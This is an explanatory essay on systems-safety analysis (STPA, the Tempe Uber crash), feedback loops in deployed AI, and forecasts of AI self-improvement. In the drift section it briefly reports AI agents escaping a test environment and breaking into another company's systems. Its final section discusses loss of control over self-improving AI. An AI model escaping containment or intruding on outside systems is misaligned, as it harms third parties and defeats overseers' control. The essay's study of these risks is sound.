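Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is anything that directs a process, such as a thermostat, a pilot or a regulator. It issues control actions, receives feedback about the results, and relies on a "process model", its representation of the state of the process. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, which can occur even when every part works as specified.

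Kroll and colleagues describe a machine-learning model in American healthcare that selected patients for extra care, using their medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because of social inequalities, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

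STPA applies the same idea before an accident. It has four steps, illustrated here with a hypothetical hospital that uses software to warn doctors that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough, such as a patient with sepsis going untreated. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows that managers set staffing and rules for doctors, doctors treat patients, and the software gives doctors feedback about patients. Third, they ask how each control action could be unsafe.

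| How a control action can be unsafe | Example: ordering antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the patient needs it | The doctor orders none for a patient with sepsis |
| Giving it creates a hazard | The doctor orders penicillin for an allergic patient |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doctor orders them after the patient's organs begin to fail |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The doctor ends the course before the infection clears |

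In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might occur. Suppose the software raises 20 alarms a shift, and only two of the patients have sepsis. Doctors learn that nine alarms in ten are false and begin to answer them late. The software meets its specification and the doctors respond sensibly to experience, but a patient dies. An analyst who looked only for broken parts would probably miss this scenario. One possible remedy is a quick blood test that a nurse can run after each alarm to give the doctor better feedback.

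### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, published its final report in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

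The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Someone looking for the last faulty component will blame the car instead. Early accounts of what the car did were partly wrong. Nine months before the final report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. They said engineers had turned the braking off because an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors.

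The NTSB found that the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each switch it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber had also not designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

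The software identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such emergencies, in case the alarm was false, and the car travelled another 60 feet in that time. The car then began to slow gently, because its design allowed hard braking only when that would prevent a collision altogether.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was a separate system that shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Commercial pressure may still have contributed, since these are the companies' own explanations and Uber's engineers solved both problems after the crash. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed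 to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as quoted by Just Auto, all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally at the time. The final report supports this in one sense, because nothing had broken and the software did what Uber had designed it to do. STAMP is meant to explain accidents of this kind. The NTSB's findings fit into a control structure as follows.

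| Controller | Control action | What went wrong | Why | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brake | Too late and too weak | Lost track of her path; held off braking | Keep the record of movement; brake hard even if a crash is unavoidable |
| Operator | Take over | Too late | Watched her phone; heard no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Second operator; camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away |
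| Uber's managers | Supervise operators | Seldom did so | Had video from inside the cars but rarely reviewed it | Automatic reports to supervisors; separate safety department |
| State of Arizona | Approve or refuse tests | Did neither | Required no application | Expert review before granting a permit |

An investigator who stops at the operator will recommend stricter enforcement of the phone ban, and one who stops at the software will recommend better recognition of pedestrians. Both remedies are worthwhile, but neither addresses the bottom two rows of the table. After the crash, Uber adopted the remedies in the first three rows, and the NTSB recommended the fourth to Arizona. Stanton and Salmon's *Actor Map and AcciMap* also moves the focus away from the driver and the pedestrian, by listing everyone who could have helped create the conditions for the crash and mapping their decisions.

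A control structure can also show a relationship between rows that a chain tends to hide. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less well when it seldom fails. Suppose that the software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 trips and the operator misses 10 per cent of such errors, so there is one crash in 10,000 trips. If engineers then halve the error rate and the operator, with less to do, misses 25 per cent, crashes rise to one in 8,000 trips even though the software makes fewer errors.

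The wider account also has a weakness, because it doesn't explain why the crash happened on 18 March. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and the company had been testing with a single operator for about five months. Its poor supervision helps to explain why a crash was likely sooner or later, but supervision was also poor on all the nights without a crash, so only the phone and the woman in the road explain the timing.

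### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe were wrong about the brakes, but their objection to stopping at the proximate cause does not depend on that detail. They argue that a narrow focus leads to narrow remedies, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for malicious users. They assume instead that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically the same. An analyst can test whether this is true of a particular risk and, if it is, should examine the incentives and surroundings that everyone shares.

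Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a war, though historians dispute how much. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. Similarly, if AI made it easier for one country to find another's hidden nuclear weapons, the second country might escalate first in a crisis because it feared losing its ability to retaliate.

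With a more attentive operator, the Tempe crash would probably not have happened. But Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the preceding year, although it seldom checked, so replacing one of them would have done little to reduce the overall risk of a crash. Uber itself could have cut that risk considerably by keeping a second operator in each car. The test's answer therefore depends on who counts as one agent and whether the question concerns a single event or the rate of such events, and an analyst has to specify both.

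*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into three classes. In the first, antecedent structural causes, existing conditions make AI more dangerous, as when competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly. In the second, antecedent AI system causes, AI changes the conditions, for instance by giving amateurs abilities that once required training. The third consists of harmful feedback loops. In one of Kilian's examples, China's policy of merging civilian and military research increased American distrust, which led to restrictions on chip sales, which sped up China's efforts to make its own chips.

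A common objection is that "structural" has no clear boundary, and Kilian concedes much of it. He calls structural risks hard to disentangle and compares his classification to the chicken and the egg. He also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which makes it difficult to say what belongs only in the third class. His examples of the second class include using AI to design a biological weapon, which most writers would call misuse. If nearly every risk has structural causes, as some researchers believe, the label cannot separate one group of risks from another.

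Following the researcher Sam Clarke, Kilian suggests that it may be clearer to treat structure as a perspective than as a category. This avoids the boundary problem, but a perspective can't be tested the way a claim can. To get a testable claim, an analyst has to name a particular mechanism, such as "companies with a close competitor spend less time on safety testing", and look for evidence of it.

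### Drift in AI development

Barkett and colleagues propose such mechanisms. They apply the "normalization of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which the space shuttle broke apart and its crew of seven died. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the erosion looked more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would affect the seals found that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

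A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last one. If each had carried a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of all 24 returning safely would still have been 29 per cent.

Barkett and colleagues argue that leading AI companies face four mechanisms that came before earlier disasters. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, companies require less proof that the next one is safe. Safety teams learn things that do not reach the people who decide whether to release a model. Companies also largely write and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees carried out a large part of the official safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

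The evidence that AI companies are drifting is mostly indirect. The paper cites safety researchers who resigned publicly and complained that their employers put products first, but people who leave over a disagreement are not a representative sample. It also cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident shows that containment failed, but showing drift would require records of earlier warnings that the company had come to regard as normal. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their historical cases. They chose well-documented disasters, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

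To address these mechanisms, they want safety staff to be able to delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and outside investigators to be as independent as the NTSB. They doubt that new rules alone will help, and Uber's experience supports this, since it already had a phone ban and a drug-testing policy that it applied only sporadically.

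Kroll and colleagues draw similar lessons from past disasters but apply them differently. They reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and regard talk of existential risk as a distraction from harms in real systems, whereas Barkett and colleagues include highly capable AI among their concerns. The two groups disagree about which losses to list in the first step of an analysis, and STPA offers no way to settle that.

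### Do system methods find more?

The obvious alternative to STPA is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers take each component in turn and ask how it could fail and what would follow. In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas report that in comparisons, analysts using STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods did and many more, in less time and for less money. But Leveson created STPA, and both of them teach it. In a 2019 study, Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results. STPA may have more to offer when people and organisations are a larger part of the system.

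*Models and methods for collision analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, compared eight methods on the Tempe crash and recommended AcciMap for investigating road collisions. When the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, published a version of the work in 2019, it noted that the comparison relied on expert judgment. The comparison is evidence about which method experts find suitable, but nobody counted how many real causes each method found or missed.

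Technology companies, including Google, have started to try these methods on software. Falzone and Thomas ran a pilot study of STPA at Google in 2021. For a study published in 2023, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners in industry. Many saw STPA and FMEA as a useful structure for assessing social and ethical risks, but they expected either to be hard to fit into fast-moving work. In a second study that year, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to AI that generates images from text. They found hazards in how teams prepared data and how models worked together, which tests of a single model would probably miss. The second study shows that the methods can find plausible hazards in AI products, but not that fixing them prevents harm.

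STPA takes a lot of work, partly because a control structure with 30 control actions gives 120 combinations to check in the third step, and each combination may need several loss scenarios. The results also depend on the analysts. Two teams may draw the control structure differently or stop at different levels of government, and AcciMap has no standard list of causes to keep them consistent.

If teams work separately, their disagreement can help estimate how many loss scenarios they all missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so if the teams were independent, it probably found about half of all scenarios. That suggests a total of 60, and since the teams found 50 between them, about 10 are missing. Software engineers use the same calculation to estimate how many bugs their inspections have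 missed. If both teams have the same training and the same blind spots, the true number of missing scenarios is higher than this estimate.

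## Feedback between a deployed model and the world it acts on

An STPA control structure shows where feedback runs but not how strong it is. If a loop is weak, an analyst can usually leave it out and model the system as a causal chain, but a strong loop can multiply a small error many times. Much of the AI research on feedback strength concerns loops that run from a model to the people it affects and back into the data used to train the next model.

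### Loop gain

The loop gain, g, is the fraction of a change that returns after one trip round a feedback loop. Suppose an outside event raises some quantity by 1. The first trip round the loop adds g, the second adds g × g, and so on, so the total change is

S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Everything after the 1 is g times the whole series. Therefore S = 1 + gS, which gives

S = 1 / (1 − g)

At a gain of 0.5, the total change is twice the first change, and at 0.9 it is ten times as large. At 1, each pass around the loop returns the change in full, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each return is larger than the last. A chain model stops after one pass, so its total equals the first change at every gain. That is nearly right at a gain of 0.1, where the true total is 1.11 times the first change, but at 0.9 it is only a tenth of the true total.

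High gains are hard to measure. Gains of 0.90 and 0.95 look similar over a single round, but they produce total effects of 10 and 20 times the first change. The full effect also takes time to appear. At a gain of 0.9, the first change and its next four returns add up to only 4.1 times the first change, so a study that ended there would miss more than half of the effect.

A balancing loop has a negative gain because its feedback opposes the original change. With a gain of −0.5, the series is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − …, which settles at about 0.67, so the loop removes a third of the change. If the gain is below −1, the loop is too strong and each correction overshoots by more than the last, as when an impatient person keeps turning the shower tap.

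The formula assumes that the gain stays constant as the change grows, which is seldom true for long. A squealing loudspeaker, for example, stops getting louder when its amplifier reaches full power. A gain above 1 means that a change will grow at first, whether in a loudspeaker or in AI that speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show where the growth will end.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

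A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Developers often see the resulting change in their data as unexplained drift and retrain the model. Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

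Suppose 10 per cent of the bank's customers would default at its lowest interest rate. For each percentage point of default that the bank predicts, it raises its rates, and actual defaults rise by ε points. The bank retrains its model every year on the previous year's customers. If θ(t) is the predicted default rate in year t, then

θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t)

If ε is 0.5 and the bank starts by predicting no defaults, its later predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 per cent, and they approach 20. The loop-gain formula gives the same limit, 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. If ε is 1.1, the later predictions are 10, 21, 33.1 and 46.4 per cent, and the eighth would exceed 100. A default rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so ε would have to fall before then.

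The stable case may be more worrying because nothing looks wrong. The bank predicts that 20 per cent of customers will default, and 20 per cent do. An auditor who tested only for accuracy would pass the model, even though the bank's pricing caused half of the defaults.

Taking the feedback loop into account does not necessarily help if the developer aims only to reduce prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. Retraining settles at a forecast of 62.5 per cent, which is correct. But a forecast of 66.7 per cent has a slightly lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 63.3 per cent of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict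 and this outweighs the error in the forecast. Similarly, a developer who minimises error in predictions about people might end up with a model that makes those people more predictable.

The general result is that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In symbols, the condition is

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far they shift when the model changes by one unit. γ is the least curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change. One round of retraining multiplies the gap between two models by at most εβ/γ, so this is an upper limit on the size of the loop gain. If the bank measures squared error, β and γ are equal and the condition is that ε is below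 1.

When the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which it does not. In one, the predictions alternate between two values forever. A traffic app could behave like this if it predicted a jam on a bridge and every driver took another route. After retraining on data from the empty bridge, the app would predict a clear road, and the drivers would return and cause a jam.

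Neural networks do not meet the curvature requirement, because their loss has many dips and ridges. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces that requirement with conditions on how the loss varies with the predictions, under which retraining ends at or near a stable model. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it uses earlier snapshots of the data as well as the latest one. In the bank example, if ε were −1.1 because a high rate made customers more careful, the yearly predictions would swing back and forth without settling. Training on the last two years together would steady them, but if ε were +1.1, it would only slow their climb.

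These results describe what happens for a given ε, but someone still has to measure ε in the world. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records but had to assume how applicants would respond to the model.

### Predictive policing

In the 2010s, American police forces began to buy software that predicts where crime will happen. PredPol, one of the best-known products, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks so that each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. But officers discover crimes where they patrol, and those discoveries go back into the software.

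In a one-pass chain, old records feed a prediction, which determines where police patrol. If the records exaggerate crime in one district, that district gets too many patrols, but the error stays about the same size. To show the effect of feedback, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled one officer choosing between two districts by drawing from an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

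If both districts have the same crime rate, new balls tend to arrive in the same proportions as those already in the urn, so any imbalance that arises by chance persists and the software never detects that the rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely.

If the crime rates differ, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 per cent. The odds that the next ball added to the urn belongs to the higher-crime district are always 1.1 times that district's current odds of being drawn, so its share keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

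With rates this close, however, the drift is very slow. In the same model, the worse district's pile of balls has to grow roughly 86-fold before its share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and about 31 billion-fold before it reaches 90. The drift is faster if crime rates differ more or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions using data on drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared two districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and removed 1 per cent of the balls each day. The worse district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share rose towards 100.

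Police records also include residents' reports of crime, which don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that these reports weaken the runaway effect without removing it, but by their formula the effect can become very small. If the software weights reports and discoveries equally, the worse district in the example of 10 and 11 per cent ends up with 53.6 per cent of patrols instead of the 52.4 per cent it should have. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful.

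As a remedy, they proposed discarding more of the discoveries from heavily patrolled districts. If officers spend 90 per cent of their time in one district, the software ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the true crime rates.

All of this evidence comes from simulation, and later field evidence does not test the loop directly. In 2018, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler reported that a randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when the software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Two of the three had helped to found PredPol. The trial covered burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report themselves, so the loop would have been weak. Drug offences would be a harder test because police mostly discover them on patrol. Los Angeles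 police stopped using PredPol in 2020.

### Models trained on model output

When developers collect text from the web to train a language model, some of it comes from earlier models. A one-way causal chain predicts that the new model will inherit some of their errors. But the new model's text can also end up in later training data, and this feedback loop could make errors accumulate from one generation to the next until the models become useless, which researchers call model collapse.

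Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous in a 2023 paper and a 2024 article in *Nature*. Their simplest case uses a bell curve in place of a language model. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) re-examines this case. Suppose a researcher fits a bell curve to 100 real measurements, draws 100 artificial ones from it, discards the originals, fits a new curve to the artificial ones, and repeats the process. Each generation inherits the whole error in the previous average, so the gain is exactly 1, and adds some random error of its own. After 100 generations, the root-mean-square error in the average is as large as the standard deviation of the original data. The spread of the curve also shrinks towards zero, so rare values disappear.

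Shumailov and colleagues also tried this with a small language model, OPT-125M. They trained it on Wikipedia text and then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. The successors began to produce text that the original model would never have produced. But according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the successors' error on real text rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. At that level, they were clearly worse than the first model but far from useless.

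These experiments replaced the old data in every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that real developers add new data to what they already have. They compared replacing data with adding to it in a mathematical model where each generation fits a linear relationship to its data. The table shows the expected squared error as a multiple of the first generation's.

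| Generation | Replace all data | Replace all data, but use a larger batch each time | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | At most 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | At most 1.6 |
| Limit | No limit | No limit | At most 1.64 |

If developers replace the data, every generation adds the same amount of error. If they keep everything, generation i learns from i batches, only one of which is new. The new random error therefore has a weight of 1/i and adds 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. In the middle column, more purely artificial data slows the growth of error but doesn't stop it.

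Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories. Error rose when they replaced the stories with model output and stayed level or fell when they added it to the originals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the original stories, so this experiment used no human text. Models that generate molecular structures also held steady when old data accumulated. Models that generate faces got worse even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement, and they stopped producing details such as glasses.

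*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for bell curves under pure replacement, but states that keeping even 1 per cent real data makes a qualitative difference. In the bell-curve example, if 1 per cent of each generation's data is new and real, the gain for errors in the average falls from 1 to 0.99. The root-mean-square error then stops growing, but only at about seven times its first-generation value. With 10 per cent real data, it stops at about 2.3 times that value.

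Part of the dispute over model collapse was about its definition. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows forever. In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse, while another cited the same graph as evidence against collapse.

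Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the most dramatic forms of collapse, since they accumulate data and try to improve its quality. Meta, for instance, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and its third on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and a senior colleague also worked on the 2024 paper, so this conclusion isn't independent of it. They take seriously the loss of rare material, which could harm minority groups in particular and might not show up in a model's average error.

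Researchers have produced model collapse in experiments, but its best-known form requires developers to discard all their real data. Kolt and colleagues, who worry about this feedback loop, also note that synthetic data has been central to building reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Synthetic data can help when something outside the loop, such as a checker for mathematical answers, removes errors before training.

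### Bias passed between people and AI

People can also pick up errors from AI and pass them on to the next system. In a one-pass chain, biased people produce biased training data, and an AI trained on that data has the same bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether the bias grows as it passes from people to the AI.

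Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1 per cent of the time. They then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65.3 per cent of new arrays as "more sad", increasing the bias from about 3 percentage points to 15.

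The network amplified the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias toward "sad" added, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every array of faces as sad. If the faces carry no information about the answer, always guessing the more common answer is the most accurate policy.

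In the next stage, new participants judged each array, saw another judgment of it and could then change their answer. Glickman and Sharot varied the source of this second judgment and what they told participants about it. The table shows how often participants chose "more sad" before they saw the second judgment, so these figures measure what participants had learned from earlier rounds, not simple copying.

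| Actual source | What participants believed | First block of trials | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Another person | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Another person | Another person | 51.5% on average | No significant trend |

The AI's larger bias contributed to the effect, and so did people's greater readiness to follow something they believed to be an AI.

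Over the whole session, participants who knowingly worked with the AI had an average bias of 6.3 points, about twice the 3.1 points in the original answers. Glickman and Sharot never trained a second AI on the new answers, so this ratio doesn't establish a loop gain of 2, which would mean runaway bias. Their experiment was a chain from people to AI to other people, not the loop in the paper's title, and the effect of another pass is unknown. The gain would probably have changed, because the network's amplification depends heavily on noise. People also corrected themselves when they worked alone. The first group's bias fell from 6.7 points in the first quarter of the trials to 1.9 in the rest.

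Another of their experiments suggests a much lower gain. Participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, while an algorithm overestimated it by about 25 points. Participants' own estimates shifted by about 2 points, or by 5 in a longer follow-up. If the next algorithm copied these estimates without amplifying them, most of the bias would disappear in one round. For the bias to grow with each round, the AI would have to amplify the bias it learns from people by more than people discount the bias in its output.

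The effect also occurs outside artificial tasks. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. After seeing some of these images, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38 per cent of trials, up from 32 per cent before. There was no such increase in a group that looked at abstract patterns instead.

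The same mechanism can reduce bias. Participants who worked with an accurate algorithm made smaller errors in their own judgments. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, simulated AI advice either reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes, and people's decisions shifted toward the advice in both cases. The result held in a replication with twice as many people per group.

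Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute on a simulated medical task, in which people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after it had stopped helping them. It also cites a case study in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. The case study is evidence from practice that AI influences people, which is one half of the loop. The paper also reports that warnings about AI errors reduced the bias people acquired, so developers or employers may be able to lower the loop's gain with little effort.

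### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) extends this idea from individual judgments to the beliefs of a population. Chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from what those people write. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this loop could entrench a false belief. In a one-pass chain, a chatbot would only nudge its users' opinions, and they would remain free to change their minds when new evidence arrived.

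In one mathematical model of this feedback, an AI adviser and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Each of them takes a noisy measurement every round. The people report their beliefs to the AI, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. The people then treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own reports, so they count their own evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI takes in these overconfident beliefs in the next round.

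Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means that they trust it as much as their own evidence. Lock-in occurs when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the round-trip gain. The AI's confidence passes to each person with weight λ₂ and comes back from N − 1 people with weight λ₁ each. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that larger populations would not automatically cross it, because people tend to trust each respondent in a poll of millions less than each friend in a conversation with five friends.

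Below the threshold, the group's estimate approaches the truth. Above it, the group's confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Later measurements therefore count for less and less, and the group becomes certain of whatever its early evidence supported. At a round-trip gain of 1.1, for example, 50 trips multiply the weight of an early measurement by about 117.

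In the theorem, "false" means only that the estimate never reaches the exact truth, so this belief need not be badly wrong. If 100 people make independent errors, the average of their first measurements alone will typically miss by about a tenth of one person's error. Lock-in is much more dangerous when early evidence misleads everyone in the same way, because later evidence can no longer correct the error.

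Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four topics, the simulated people converged on a view near one end of the scale. The mathematical model cannot fully explain this. On one topic, the average opinion moved from near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale to about 0.9, whereas combining opinions by averaging should have left it near the middle. The language model probably added its own bias. The simulated people also received no new evidence about the topics, so the simulation couldn't test whether they would resist correction.

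Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They then checked for a sudden change in trend on the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Variety turned downward at all three. A separate analysis of the most active users gave weaker support. All six of its measures pointed to less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not.

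Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why variety fell. A feedback loop could explain it, but a new version could also be better at certain tasks and therefore attract more messages about them. The loop also requires that users' altered opinions went into the training of the next version, which their data don't show.

Research on recommendation algorithms offers a precedent for caution. Researchers have worried for years that these algorithms trap people in echo chambers by showing them more of what they already like. Qiu and colleagues report that some studies found this effect and others did not, and that systematic reviews have reached no firm conclusion.

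Companies that run chatbots could test lock-in more directly by randomly assigning users to different versions and following them over time. Outside researchers could run a smaller trial with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Either design could measure how far a chatbot shifts people's beliefs. To estimate the loop gain, researchers would also need to train a new model on each group's later writing and compare the models.

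## Feedback in forecasts of AI progress

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for ways to improve the next model. If the next model does this work better, the one after it may arrive sooner. Many forecasts of catastrophic harm from AI depend on the strength of this one reinforcing loop.

A stronger feedback loop leaves less time between a warning and the damage. Suppose a model shows early signs of a dangerous ability three doublings of capability before AI could do serious harm with it, and defenders need a year to prepare. They have 18 months if capability doubles every six months, but only nine, which is too few, if it doubles every three. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate of acceleration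 determines how quickly the risks increase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that people might be more likely to lose control of AI that can build its own successors.

### A model with one parameter

Eth and Davidson (2025) asked in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* whether this loop could produce extremely fast progress without more computer chips. The answer depends largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency doubles when, for example, better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with half the computing power.

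Suppose that AI does all the research and nothing else limits it. When software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research goes twice as fast. But the easiest ideas go first, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

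At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the one before and takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 1.19 times as long. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time and progress is exponential. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (a 1,024-fold improvement) take about 6 years at r = 1.2, 10 years at r = 1 and 25 years at r = 0.8.

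At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. Software cannot improve without limit, so r must eventually fall. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), therefore models how far software is from its limits and how much progress speeds up at the moment of automation. This initial jump can matter as much as r. If automation cut the first doubling from a year to a month, ten doublings would take about six months at r = 1.2 and about two years at r = 0.8. Defenders could therefore have very little time even when r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

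### Estimating r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Neither rate is well known. They cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grow two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort is assumed to triple every year, in line with these figures, the estimates of software progress that they collect give very different values of r.

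| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 0.92 |
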